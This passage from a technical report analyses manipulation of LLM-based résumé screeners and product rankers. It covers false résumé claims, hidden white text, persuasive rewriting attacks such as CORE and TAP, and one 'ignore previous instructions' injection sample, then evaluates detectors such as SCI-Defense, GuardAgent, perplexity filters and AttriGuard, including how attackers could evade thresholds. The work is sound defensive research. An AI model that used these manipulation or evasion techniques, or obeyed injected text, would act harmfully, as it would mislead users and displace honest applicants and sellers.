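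All the letters came from models, so the experiment doesn't show how a human-written letter would have done. It suggests that the advantage Xu and colleagues measured would be smaller if the screener read the whole application. They also found two remedies that reduced the model's preference for its own writing over human writing by 17% to 63%: telling the model to ignore where a text came from, and taking a majority vote with smaller models that are worse at recognising their own output.

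### Following a false claim through the screener

Suppose an employer wants a warehouse supervisor with a forklift licence and ten years' experience, and 200 people apply. One has the licence and has supervised a team, but has only two years' experience. He adds a sentence to his résumé claiming ten. An AI screener retrieves the résumés closest to the advertisement, scores each one in a separate model call, and summarises the top five for the recruiter.

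The false sentence barely raises the résumé's similarity score at the retrieval step. In the earlier retrieval example, copied wording that made up a fifth of the résumé raised the score from 0.60 to 0.73. A single copied sentence making up 2% of the text would raise it only to 0.61, which matters only if the résumé was already very close to the cut-off. The useful check at this step is to compute the embedding only from text visible on the page, which excludes the sentence if the applicant wrote it in white.

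The claim raises the applicant's score. Suppose the isolated call reports his years of experience, whether he has a licence, and whether he has supervised anyone. Ordinary code then gives half a point per year of experience (up to five points), three points for the licence and two for supervising. If he has the licence and has supervised someone, he scores 6 with two years' experience and 10 with ten. If the fifth-best applicant has 8, claiming ten years gets him onto a shortlist of five. Markers around the résumé don't prevent this, because the claim doesn't instruct the model to do anything. Requiring a whole number doesn't either, because 2 and 10 are both whole numbers.

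A better design has the isolated call return the start and end dates of each job, and the code adds up the time. If the sentence gives ten years but the dates add up to two, the code can use the lower figure or send the résumé to a person. This is one way to follow Baxi and colleagues' recommendation that screeners extract evidence instead of relying on what applicants say about themselves. It also leaves less room for writing style to affect the score. But it doesn't work if the applicant has changed the dates too.

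The recruiter reads in the summary that the applicant "has ten years' experience", with no indication that this is only his claim. The summary could display the part of the page behind each figure, and a claim in white text would then appear as an empty space. The recruiter can also call former employers, which is practical for five people but not for 200. If the claim is false, she should run the ranking again without it, because it kept the applicant in sixth place from getting an interview.

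The table shows which check catches each version of the lie.

| Version of the false claim | Reading only visible text | Adding up the dates | Asking former employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented job with dates, in white text | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Visible sentence, true dates | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Visible sentence, false dates | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |

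The EU AI Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk. Article 15 will require high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and to resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. For hiring software, this duty starts on 2 December 2027, after a postponement described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

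## Detection by inspecting the items

A shop with a million listings can't check every claim in them. With less work, software can read each item's text for signs that someone wrote it to influence the ranker, then remove or demote those items. The filter could reduce the selection residual because it doesn't have to find a command. How useful it is depends on the share of manipulated items it catches and on its *false-positive rate*, the share of honest items it flags.

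### Four signals

The simplest filter is a list of promotional words. Nimase and colleagues used 24 words and 54 phrases, including "best", "must" and "top choice", and flagged every description that contained at least one. Such a list misses boasts that use other words, such as a claim that a blender "outshines the competition". It also flags honest text that uses the listed words for ordinary reasons. Their list flagged at most 4% of the original texts in four product collections, but 20% in a mixed collection that included news articles, debates and web pages. The list has no threshold to adjust, so an operator who wants fewer false flags has to change the words.

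The second signal is perplexity. For a text of $m$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A filter flags texts above some limit, which works on the odd strings that optimisation programs produce. In GEO-Bench, STS made descriptions nine times as perplexing as the originals, StealthRank about four times and RAF about one and a half times. TAP, the zero-shot passage and the six strongest rewriting styles all made descriptions *more* predictable. So perplexity exposed only the suffixes optimised on the ranker's weights, which hardly moved the ranking anyway.

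A perplexity filter can do worse than chance. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026), one such filter flagged 15 of 616 manipulated documents (2.4%) and 252 of 5,544 honest ones (4.5%). Before filtering, 345 manipulated documents were in the ranker's top five. The filter removed eight of these, but four other manipulated documents moved up into the top five, leaving 341.

Perplexity filters can miss planted texts because honest writing varies so much. In one test in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, honest passages had a mean perplexity of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1, while the planted ones clustered around 12.2, well within the honest range. In a collection of financial texts, the planted passages were more fluent than the honest ones, and a filter for high perplexity missed them all. Flagging low perplexity instead would have penalised good honest passages.

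The third signal comes from a language model acting as a judge. Nimase and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B whether a description contained content meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. A judge can detect manipulation from a text's meaning, regardless of wording, but it misses anything it takes for ordinary marketing. It also reads text that the attacker wrote, so the attacker may be able to influence the judge as well as the ranker.

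Finally, an operator can train a classifier on examples of manipulated and honest text. The classifier learns whatever separates the two sets, which may be a quirk of the attacks in the training data. This may have happened with the guard that Yin and colleagues trained. A ready-made classifier for harmful content cannot replace one trained this way. When Yu and colleagues tried one on CORE's arguments and imitation reviews, it flagged only 0.2% to 0.3% of them, because text such as a long recommendation of a hose contains nothing harmful.

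### What got past the filters in GEO-Bench

Nimase and colleagues set the judge's threshold so that it flagged 6% of the original descriptions, about the same share as the keyword list flagged. They then replaced every flagged edit with the original text and measured how much of the rank gain remained. The last column shows the results for the two filters combined, which together flagged 10% of the originals.

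| Method | Gain, no filter | Judge flags | Keyword list flags | Gain left after judge | Gain left after keyword list | Gain left after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, Llama attacker | 0.179 | 60% | 44% | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| TAP, Qwen attacker | 0.177 | 22% | 43% | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| Content Improvement | 0.125 | 31% | 74% | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Quotes | 0.105 | 76% | 40% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
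| Statistics | 0.090 | 74% | 19% | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Authoritative | 0.083 | 10% | 31% | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 100% | 54% | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |

The judge flagged 76% of the edits that added quotations, but only 31% of the general content improvements and 10% of the authoritative rewrites. Most of the content improvements it flagged hadn't raised the product's rank, so removing them reduced Content Improvement's average gain by only about a seventh. The share of targets that the method moved to first place fell from 22% to 21%.

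The keyword list caught different edits, removing most of the gain from Content Improvement, which is full of words like "best", but little of the gain from added statistics. With both filters, attackers gained much less, but TAP with the Qwen attacker still kept nearly half its gain, about 0.7 places in a list of ten.

That attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, the same model as the judge. The judge flagged 22% of the Qwen attacker's passages and 60% of a Llama attacker's, so it may be less likely to flag writing in its own style. Nimase and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

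### How a good separation score can hide a weak filter

Detectors are often summarized by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated text scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The judge's AUROC for Content Improvement was 0.91, which sounds far better than a 31% detection rate.

Suppose a judge scores 100 honest descriptions, and seven of them, written by unusually pushy sellers, score very high. Every manipulated description scores just below those seven and above the other 93, so the AUROC is 0.93. But a filter whose threshold flags only six honest descriptions catches none of the manipulated ones, because that threshold has to be above the seventh honest score. The AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, while a filter uses one, and at a low false-positive rate only the highest-scoring honest descriptions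 affect where that threshold is set.

The threshold also has to suit the catalogue. When Nimase and colleagues set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on four collections and applied it to the one left out, it flagged 43% of the original descriptions in a collection of 30 products and none in a collection of 399. They recommend setting the threshold separately for each catalogue, but an operator then needs items known to be honest, which are hard to find. The original descriptions count as honest in these experiments, although their sellers may already have optimised them.

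The detection rates come from one 2024 model acting as judge with one prompt, and a newer model might do better. The rates could also overstate how well detection works, because no attacker tried to evade the judge.

### SCI-Defense: scoring the argument

Yu and colleagues based SCI-Defense on the observation that texts like CORE's contain arguments for the product. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, reads each item's full text along with the names of the competing items. It scores the text from 0 to 1 on each of five persuasion devices: appeals to authority, social proof, scarcity or urgency, disparaging comparisons, and reasoning that leads the reader step by step to the product. The prompt describes a harmless and a manipulative use of each device. For example, a single safety certification should score low, and many endorsements should score high. The judge doesn't assess whether the item's claims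 are true.

The program then combines the five scores $s_j$, using weights $w_j$ that add up to 1. With $m$ as the highest of the five, the overall score is

$$S = \max\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j s_j,\; b(m)\Big), \qquad b(m) = 0.5 + 0.6\,(m - 0.65) \text{ if } m \ge 0.65, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

SCI-Defense flags the item if $S$ is at least 0.55. The judge scores in steps of 0.1, and $b(0.7) = 0.53$ while $b(0.8) = 0.59$, so in practice SCI-Defense flags an item when any one device scores at least 0.8.

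In one test attack, an imitation review raised an engine hose from tenth place to first. The judge gave the review 0.9 for step-by-step reasoning, 0.8 for disparaging comparisons and zero for the rest. The weighted sum was 0.34, but $b(0.9) = 0.65$, so SCI-Defense flagged the hose and put it back in tenth place.

Two other checks run alongside the judge and use less compute. One computes perplexity over windows of ten tokens, so that a long normal description can't dilute a short garbled string. The other looks for suspiciously relevant text that is unusually dense with search terms, specifications and uses. If any of the three checks flags an item, SCI-Defense moves it to the bottom of the ranking and records why.

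The main test used 1,152 attacks, with one CORE argument and one CORE review for each of 480 Amazon queries and 96 web queries. None of the attacks relied on a command. Yu and colleagues chose the thresholds on separate queries. SCI-Defense detected 89.6% of the arguments and 96.2% of the reviews, and flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted an item into the top three. The judge was responsible for almost all of the detection, since the other two checks alone caught only 1% to 2% of the attacks. On web pages, where the arguments sound less like a sales pitch, detection fell to 50% for arguments and 77% for reviews.

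CORE's texts are also long, with a median of 4,444 characters for attacked listings and 1,240 for honest ones. A filter that flagged anything over 3,437 characters caught 87% of the arguments and 80% of the reviews, with a false-positive rate of 1.1%. To test whether SCI-Defense was only measuring length, Yu and colleagues cut the attacked listings to the length of honest ones. The length filter became useless, but the persuasion scores still gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.96.

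But at the normal threshold, SCI-Defense missed 172 of the 197 shortened attacks that succeeded. Shortened attacks put the item in the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases, compared with 51% at full length. With SCI-Defense running, they still did so in 15% to 19% of cases. Only about 7% of the Amazon targets reached the top three without any attack, so a short argument could still roughly double a seller's chances.

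SCI-Defense also missed other kinds of text. It flagged 70% of rewrites that added invented quotations, but 13% of those that added invented citations and only 2% to 3% of those that added statistics or an authoritative tone. A passage listing every conceivable user and use of a product raised the product's rank in 17.5% of queries, and SCI-Defense flagged one such passage in 120. These rewrites and passages moved rankings much less than CORE did.

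The shortened attacks come closest to simulating an attacker who adapts, but they were only cut, not rewritten to score below 0.8. Yu and colleagues leave a full adaptive test to future work. GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the items and judged them, which may have made the attacks easier to recognise, although GPT-4o made the same decision on 98.9% of 720 texts. TopCited.ai, which the paper lists with its authors' affiliations, already uses SCI-Defense in production, so an independent test would be useful.

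### GuardAgent: revising the rules after mistakes

SCI-Defense's list of devices is fixed. *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a conference next February, lets a model rewrite its own detection rules.

A model starts with a few general rules, such as watching for exaggerated claims. In training, it sees pairs of texts, one honest and one manipulated, and has to pick the manipulated one and explain its choice. The program checks each choice and saves the mistakes. After three mistakes, a model reviews what it overlooked in the manipulated texts and what misled it in the honest ones, and revises the rules. When GuardAgent later checks a new item, it retrieves the three most similar training examples and gives them to GPT-5 with the final rules. GPT-5 answers yes or no and gives its reasons.

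Yang and colleagues tested this detector on the titles of musical instruments on Amazon and the names of businesses on Yelp. The table compares it with three other detectors on the same texts.

| Detector | Amazon, caught | Amazon, honest flagged | Yelp, caught | Yelp, honest flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Same model, initial rules only | 75% | 8% | 48% | 0% |
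| Trained classifier (RoBERTa) | 60% | 8% | 64% | 4% |
| Perplexity | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Revising the rules clearly helped, but the attacks were quite different from CORE. Most of them introduced typos or stray punctuation into a title, swapped words for near-synonyms or added a few positive words, and one had ChatGPT rewrite the title. They contain no commands, so they fall within the selection residual, but a title like "Bginner Electric Guitar" is easier to spot than a well-written argument. GuardAgent did worst on the swapped words, which leave a title looking normal.

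GuardAgent also caught every example of DrunkAgent, an attack it hadn't seen in training. The printed example explicitly tells the model to ignore its previous instructions, amid rows of exclamation marks. A defence against instruction injection should catch that anyway, so the 100% detection rate is weak evidence of how well GuardAgent handles the selection residual. No attacker in the tests adapted to GuardAgent. Its training also requires the right answer each time, and a shop often never finds out which of its listings were manipulated.

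### Rewriting the text instead of flagging it

An operator can also try to remove the manipulation without deciding which items were manipulated. In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to correct product titles before they reached a recommender. For sports products, typos had raised the average share of users who saw a target item in their top 50 from 0.28% to 1.49%, and correcting the titles lowered it to 0.35%. Replacing words with similar ones had raised the share to 1.55%, and correction lowered it only to 1.51%.

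*Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) describes a method for deleting or replacing items in a user's history that other shoppers rarely combine with the rest. This may help after a clickbait listing has attracted a stray click, but it doesn't change the listing's text.

Yu and colleagues compared SCI-Defense with two other methods, paraphrasing every item in neutral language and truncating every description to 500 characters. Of 105 successful CORE attacks, paraphrasing blocked 98, while truncating and SCI-Defense each blocked 104. Paraphrasing pushed 4.0% of honest items out of the top three, compared with 4.5% for truncating and 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

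Paraphrasing and cutting worked better than SCI-Defense against rewrites that added things like quotations, statistics or an authoritative tone. Of 51 successful rewrites, paraphrasing blocked 35, cutting blocked 30 and SCI-Defense blocked 10. But paraphrasing also pushed out 30 of 44 items that had reached the top three with an ordinary change of style, such as simpler language. Yu and colleagues count this as harm to honest sellers, but an employer who doesn't want writing style to affect the shortlist might want this effect. Paraphrasing also doesn't remove false claims, such as an invented forklift licence.

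### When few items are manipulated

Suppose a catalogue has 10,000 items and 1% of them are manipulated. A filter that catches 31% of manipulated items at a 6% false-positive rate, like the GEO-Bench judge with Content Improvement, would flag 31 of the 100 manipulated items and 594 of the 9,900 unmanipulated ones. Only about 5% of its 625 flags would be correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the items is manipulated, and the filter catches a share $r$ of them and flags a share $f$ of the honest ones, the share of its flags that are right is

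$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The table applies this to several of the filters. Each filter faced different attacks, so the rows don't show which filter is best.

| Filter and type of text | Caught | Honest flagged | Flags that are right if 1% are manipulated | If 10% are manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* | 2.4% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 6% |
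| GEO-Bench judge, Content Improvement | 31% | 6% | 5% | 36% |
| GEO-Bench judge, Quotes | 76% | 6% | 11% | 58% |
| GuardAgent, Amazon titles | 88% | 3% | 23% | 77% |
| SCI-Defense, full-length CORE texts | 93% | 1.2% | 44% | 90% |

Both prevalences are plausible. About 1% of the résumés in the hireEZ data contained hidden text, and probably at least one in ten reviews on shopping platforms is fake. Yang and colleagues report that 97% of GuardAgent's flags on Amazon titles were correct, but half of their test titles were manipulated. If only one title in a hundred were manipulated, 23% of the flags would be correct. An item that the perplexity filter flags is less likely to be manipulated than one picked at random.

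A shop can improve these odds somewhat by checking only the items that reach the top of a ranking. In the tests of SCI-Defense, attacked items reached the top three 57% of the time. Honest items would get there about 30% of the time, since there are three places for ten items. If 1% of all items are manipulated, nearly 2% of those in the top three are, and the share of SCI-Defense's flags that are correct rises from 44% to about 60%. The filter also wrongly flags far fewer honest items, because it checks far fewer of them.

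### Who gets flagged by mistake

Being moved to the bottom of the ranking is nearly as bad for an honest seller as not being listed. The seller will at least notice that sales have dropped and can reword the listing, but a job applicant gets the same rejection as any other unsuccessful applicant and never learns that a filter was involved.

In a pool of 200 applicants with two manipulated résumés, a filter with a 6% false-positive rate flags about twelve honest people. If it catches 31% of manipulated résumés, it will probably miss at least one of the two. When Yu and colleagues had their judge score the same texts repeatedly, the scores hardly varied, so an honest applicant flagged by one employer would probably be flagged by every other employer using the same filter.

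Some honest texts are also more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. When Yu and colleagues removed the authority score from SCI-Defense, the false-positive rate fell from 1.2% to 0.5%, and the system still caught as many CORE attacks. So more than half of the honest texts it had flagged were flagged because of their certifications or endorsements. Yu and colleagues kept the score because it is meant to catch invented endorsements. In hiring, a similar rule might wrongly flag the applicants with the most certificates. A perplexity filter might wrongly flag people who write in a second language.

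These are good reasons to tell people about a flag and let them appeal. Yu and colleagues designed SCI-Defense so that every flag identifies an item and a reason, and Yang and colleagues recommend human review for decisions with serious consequences. An appeal can provide facts the filter didn't have. For example, SCI-Defense doesn't check whether claims are true, so a seller it flags for citing five safety certifications can resolve the flag by sending the certificates.

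A notice also helps manipulators. A seller who learns that his comparisons scored 0.8 can tone them down to 0.7 and resubmit. This kind of feedback made TAP so effective against rankers. The operator can make this harder by giving the reason without the score and limiting how often a seller may resubmit. Keeping the reason secret would protect the filter better, but if 1% of items are manipulated, most of the sellers denied an explanation would be honest, even with SCI-Defense.

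Human review also takes time. With the 5% filter, a reviewer has to read about 20 flagged items to find one manipulated item, which may be too many for a large shop. An employer with 200 applicants has only about a dozen flagged résumés to read, so it has little excuse for rejecting any of them unread.

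## Detection by testing the selection

An operator can test for manipulation by changing what the agent reads and checking whether the selection changes. These tests don't need a description of what manipulation looks like, whereas a text filter relies on an item's wording to identify an intent to influence the ranker. Most of the tests take extra model calls, and their results still need interpreting.

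The table shows the extra work each test adds when a model ranks ten items in one call, and the evidence that the test works against selection attacks.

| Test | Extra work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the list and rank it again | 4 to 19 calls | Measured for attacks on the order; persuasive wording survives it |
| Remove each item in turn | 10 calls | Apparently none |
| Reduce all items to facts and rank again | 11 calls | A close relative measured as a defence, not as a detector |
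| Compare with another kind of ranker | 10 scores from a small model | Average effects of edits only |
| Insert items of known quality | None, if they join the existing list | Measured without attacks |
| Attribute the answer to its sources | Dozens of calls | Measured for injected commands |
| Have people check rejected items | 149 readings, for an error rate of 2% | Sampling arithmetic |
| Compare the agent with its own past | No model calls | A vendor's proposal, without results for selections |

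### How much a ranking changes by itself

The operator has to know how much the ranking varies anyway before blaming a change on an item. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026), which concerns attacks on recommenders that search the web, replayed eight unmodified sets of sources 20 times each as a control. In seven sets the target item never made the list, and in the eighth it came third every time. The wording of the answers varied more, with one set producing 16 different texts in 20 runs. It therefore makes sense to compare ranks and ignore the wording.

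Rankings under attack were less stable. In ten replays of each of 62 attack texts, the target came first 94% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5. A single run can therefore miss an attack. If a text works in 58% of runs, three independent runs will all miss it about 7% of the time.

The order of the items adds more variation. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, proposed a method called *permutation self-consistency* to average it out. The model ranks the same items $m$ times in random orders, and a program finds the ranking that disagrees least with all the results:

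$$\bar\sigma = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{m} d(\hat\sigma_i, \sigma).$$

Here $\hat\sigma_i$ is the ranking from run $i$, and $d$ is the number of pairs of items that appear in opposite orders in two rankings. If three runs give ABC, ABC and BCA, the result is ABC, which differs from the third run on two pairs and matches the other two runs. Tang and colleagues used 20 runs, but five gave about two thirds of the improvement. They measured ranking quality using models from 2023, without attacks.

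*Ranked by Position* (Zhang, Cheng and Chen, 2026) tested an attack that changes only the order of the items. The attacker sends 25 items to a shared ranking service and can choose how to arrange them. Trying 50 arrangements moved an item from outside the top five into the top five in 12% of cases for films and in up to 57% for books. The attack didn't change the items' texts, so it involved no command. Telling the model to ignore the order made practically no difference in any of five phrasings.

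Rankers that gave less consistent results under ordinary shuffling of the items were also easier to attack, with a correlation of −0.97 across 24 combinations of model and product type. An operator can therefore estimate how vulnerable a ranker is by shuffling the items, without staging an attack. A seller can normally influence the order of the items only indirectly, through retrieval.

Shuffling the items doesn't remove the effect of their wording, so an item that comes first in every order may be the best one or just the most persuasively worded. For detection, shuffling is mainly useful as a measure of noise. If a toaster moves between second and fourth place depending on the order, a two-place change in some other test could easily be noise.

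Newer rankers avoid the repeated calls. The ranker in *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) restricts which parts of the prompt the model can relate to each other, so item order has almost no effect on a single run. This requires access to the model's internals and can reduce ranking quality. In a comparison in *Ranked by Position*, such a design lowered a standard quality score from 0.829 to 0.784 for films and from 0.618 to 0.510 for books. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) warns that equal average exposure at every position doesn't by itself make rankings consistent when the order changes.

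### Removing one item

To test an item, the operator deletes it, ranks the rest again and compares the two orders. The test can't show whether the item's text raised its own rank, because the deleted item has no rank in the second run. If a toaster reached first place through clever wording, deleting it moves the others up by one without changing their order, just as it would if the toaster deserved first place.

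The test can detect harm that one item does to another, $\Delta_{i \to j}$. In the earlier hiring example, the 40th-ranked applicant's remark about inflated job titles moved a rival from second place to twentieth. Without that applicant's résumé, the rival returns to second. In pointwise ranking, the test never detects anything because no résumé affects another's score.

Deleting an item also shifts the later ones forward in the prompt, which can change their ranks. The operator can reduce this problem by replacing the deleted item with a neutral one and repeating the test in several orders. With five orders, testing ten items takes 55 calls, five for the full list and 50 for the altered lists.

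Groups of false reviews defeat the test. In the toaster example, ten false reviews lowered the share of reviews that complain of uneven browning from 20% to 16%, below the 18% the agent needs to report a fault. Deleting any one of the 50 reviews leaves the share at 16.3% or less, so no single review seems to matter. The operator would have to delete six reviews at once to raise it above 18%, and there are almost 16 million ways to choose six from 50.

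With only five false reviews, by contrast, deleting any one of the 37 reviews that don't complain about browning brings the fault back into the summary, and 32 of those reviews are honest. It would make more sense to delete groups of reviews that one person might control, such as all those from new accounts. No one seems to have published measurements of how often removing items catches a selection attack.

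### Ranking the facts

Normalised re-ranking can detect promotion. The operator reduces every item to the same few types of verified fact, has the same model rank the items on those facts alone, and compares the result with the ranking from the full texts. For ten toasters, this takes ten calls to extract the facts and one to rank the toasters. A shop that already has the price, return rate and laboratory results in its database needs only the ranking call.

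Suppose an agent recommends three of six toasters:

| Toaster | Rank with full listings | Rank with facts only | Places gained with full listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| A | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| F | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Toaster D ranks four places higher with the full listings. A, B, C and E each drop one place because D passes them, and C is no longer recommended.

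The operator then ranks the full listings again, replacing only D's listing with a list of its facts. If D drops to fifth, D's own text raised it. Like $\Delta_i$, the drop estimates the effect of that text, with the list of facts as the unedited version. If D stays first, some other text is probably responsible, such as a remark about A in another listing.

Even if D's text raised it, the seller may have done nothing wrong. D might have extra-wide slots, which the list of facts leaves out, or its listing might be clearer. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, measured how much honest presentation matters. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each candidate's résumé in five forms, including bullet points, continuous prose and AI-polished text. Six small open models scored every résumé separately.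 When both résumés in a pair changed form, the models changed their decision about which was better in 28.5% to 45.6% of cases, depending on the model.

Nobody in that experiment was cheating, so a change in rank after normalisation doesn't prove manipulation. (A fifth of the pairs were equally qualified, so changing the decision between them does no harm.) The operator should first measure how far honest items usually move. When Yu and colleagues paraphrased every item in neutral language, honest items moved by 0.68 places on average, probably in part because the attacked items fell past them. A move of one place is therefore too close to the average to deserve a closer look, but D's move of four places does deserve one.

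Their experiment also comes closest to testing this method against selection attacks. Paraphrasing stopped nearly all the successful CORE attacks and required ten extra calls per ranking. But Yu and colleagues used the paraphrased ranking in place of the original and didn't look for items that differed between the two. They measured how well the method protects a ranking, so its detection and false-positive rates remain unknown.

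The test does not detect false facts. If an applicant with two years' experience claims ten and nobody has checked, "ten years" goes into the list of facts and the two rankings agree. Their agreement shows only that the wording made little difference. Employers have usually verified very little of a résumé at the screening stage.

### Another ranker and control items

An operator can check a selection with less compute by using a cross-encoder, which can rate text written to impress differently from a language model, as it did in the test with added quotations. Text that also repeats the shopper's words might do well with both. Nimase and colleagues report average shifts, from which an operator can't tell how many honest items this comparison would flag. A second language model would probably add less, since largely the same edits worked on all four language models in GEO-Bench.

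A ranker that is insensitive to wording can still be a poor reference. In Chen and Xiao's experiment, only 4.0% of BM25's decisions changed when the form of the résumés changed, partly because the rewrites kept many of the key phrases. But BM25 scored the stronger candidate higher in only 49% of pairs, so many disagreements with it would be due to BM25's mistakes.

With control items, the operator can compare the agent's selection with a known right answer. For *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés from 186 real job advertisements. They started with a résumé that met every requirement, then removed one to three required qualifications or added preferred ones, so they knew which candidate was better. Nine models picked the better candidate in 44% to 93% of pairs that differed by one qualification, and in 73% to 99%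 of pairs that differed by three.

The models could also decline to choose, and they did so in most of their errors. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick the better candidate in about 4% of pairs, but it chose the weaker one in only 7% of those failures, or about three pairs in a thousand.

An operator could use this to test a suspicious résumé. The control would list the same qualifications in plain language, plus one that the applicant lacks. If the model still prefers the applicant's résumé, the wording is a more likely cause than an ordinary error in comparing qualifications. The three-in-a-thousand figure is probably too optimistic here, because Castleman and colleagues' pairs came from a common base résumé, and Chen and Xiao's results suggest that models make more mistakes when styles differ. Neither study included attacks.

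Controls may also reveal a change in the agent's criteria. A shop could keep two fictional toasters on its test list, one that browns better and one that costs less. If the agent prefers the one that browns better, but prefers the cheaper one for the same request after loading a new skill file, the file has probably changed the agent's priorities. Adding controls to an existing list takes no extra calls, but they occupy places in the ranking, so the program has to remove them and move the real items up before anyone sees the result.

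### Tracing an answer to its sources

Attribution estimates how much each source contributed to an answer. *ContextCite* (2024) does this by leaving out random groups of sources and measuring how probable the original answer is each time. It then fits a linear model to the results and uses each source's weight as its score. An operator can inspect the sources with the highest scores. In two tests with planted commands, the planted text had the highest score more than 95% of the time.

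That result has little bearing on selections. "Buy toaster D" depends heavily on D's listing, so the listing would score high whether or not it is honest. Attributing the agent's reasons is more useful. If the agent warns that rival products may contain blizyester, the invented substance in Davidson and colleagues' attack, attribution should lead to the page that the seller planted.

A more serious objection is that attribution explains why the agent chose an item but not why it left another out. If the agent omits a toaster, the answer has no sentence about it to attribute. The operator can instead supply a sentence, such as "Buy toaster A", and measure how its probability changes after removing one listing at a time from what the model reads. A sharp rise after removing a listing would suggest that this listing had kept A out of the answer.

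Removing sources from the model's context can explain A's absence only if the model read about A in the first place. If the retriever never returned A, the operator has to check the retriever instead, which takes no language-model calls. The retriever can compute a score for any item in the collection, so the operator can see where A ranked and what ranked above it. If A ranks eleventh in a system that keeps ten, and one seller owns four of the listings above it, crowding out is a plausible explanation.

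Other methods search the whole collection for the cause. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system in which a user reports a wrong answer with a feedback button and a program identifies the poisoned texts responsible. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) also deals with assigning responsibility for poisoned knowledge. Traceback depends on somebody noticing the error. A shopper whose toaster browns unevenly might report that the summary never mentioned the problem, but a recruiter who gets five plausible applicants sees no error to report.

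### Can AttriGuard test a selection?

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a rerun to tool calls. When an agent proposes a call, a language model rewrites everything the agent has read from outside, keeping the information but reducing its power to steer the agent. For example, it turns orders into third-person descriptions. A stricter setting also weakens arguments, so that a reason why something must happen becomes a report that the text contains that claim. The agent then runs again on the rewritten material, with its earlier actions held fixed. AttriGuard allows the call only if a sufficiently similar one appears in the rerun.

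AttriGuard blocked every attack in tests with four standard kinds of injected instruction. Attackers who could adapt their text to it succeeded in 7% of cases with one model and 10% with another. The defence used roughly twice as many tokens and took about three times as long.

AttriGuard's scope excludes the situations that most resemble selection, namely attacks that only change what the agent writes, such as a biased review of a paper, and tasks in which the user lets outside content fully determine the action. A shopping agent does make a tool call when it buys something, but AttriGuard would probably let a manipulated purchase through. Suppose the user asks for a good toaster, and the agent proposes to buy toaster D, but the rerun buys toaster A. Both calls use the same tool, so AttriGuard uses a language model to check whether buying D is consistent with the user's request, and D would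 probably pass because it is a toaster. In all the adaptive attacks that succeeded in He and colleagues' tests, the attacker's aim could similarly pass for a reasonable part of the user's task.

An operator could replace that judgement with a direct comparison of the two choices, which would turn AttriGuard into a form of normalised re-ranking. The stricter rewriting might work especially well against CORE's step-by-step arguments, since it is meant to weaken that kind of reasoning. But He and colleagues didn't test it on selections, and it might also weaken honest listings, which give reasons to buy too.

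### Items that nobody sees

Users can rarely notice an omission, so the operator has to look through the rejected items. In the simplest audit, a person checks a random sample of them and judges whether each one belonged on the list.

If a share $p$ of the rejected items are there by mistake, $n$ random checks find none of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find at least one with 95% probability, the reviewer needs

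$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $p = 2\%$ this gives 148.3, so 149 checks are enough. For $p = 1\%$, it takes 299. The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every mistake. If she recognises only 80% of them, she needs 186 checks instead of 149 for $p = 2\%$.

The figure of 149 checks also assumes a large collection. A recruiter who shortlists five of 200 applicants rejects 195, and 2% of those is about four people. The recruiter then needs to check 102 résumés, which is still more than half of those rejected.

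Finding no mistakes in 149 checks suggests that fewer than 2% of the rejections are wrong, but it doesn't rule out an attack on one particular competitor. If a shop has 10,000 rejected listings and a seller has pushed one competitor out of the results, a random sample of 149 has only a 1.5% chance of including that competitor. The operator can improve the chance of finding it by also checking items just below the cut-off, items that rank much higher on facts alone, and items that recently disappeared from the results. These targeted checks should be added to the random sample, because only the random sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate.

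An audit finds mistakes, whatever their cause. A qualified applicant may have lost her place because a rival manipulated the ranking or because the model misread her résumé. In either case, the employer should correct the decision and can then rerun the ranking to look for the cause.

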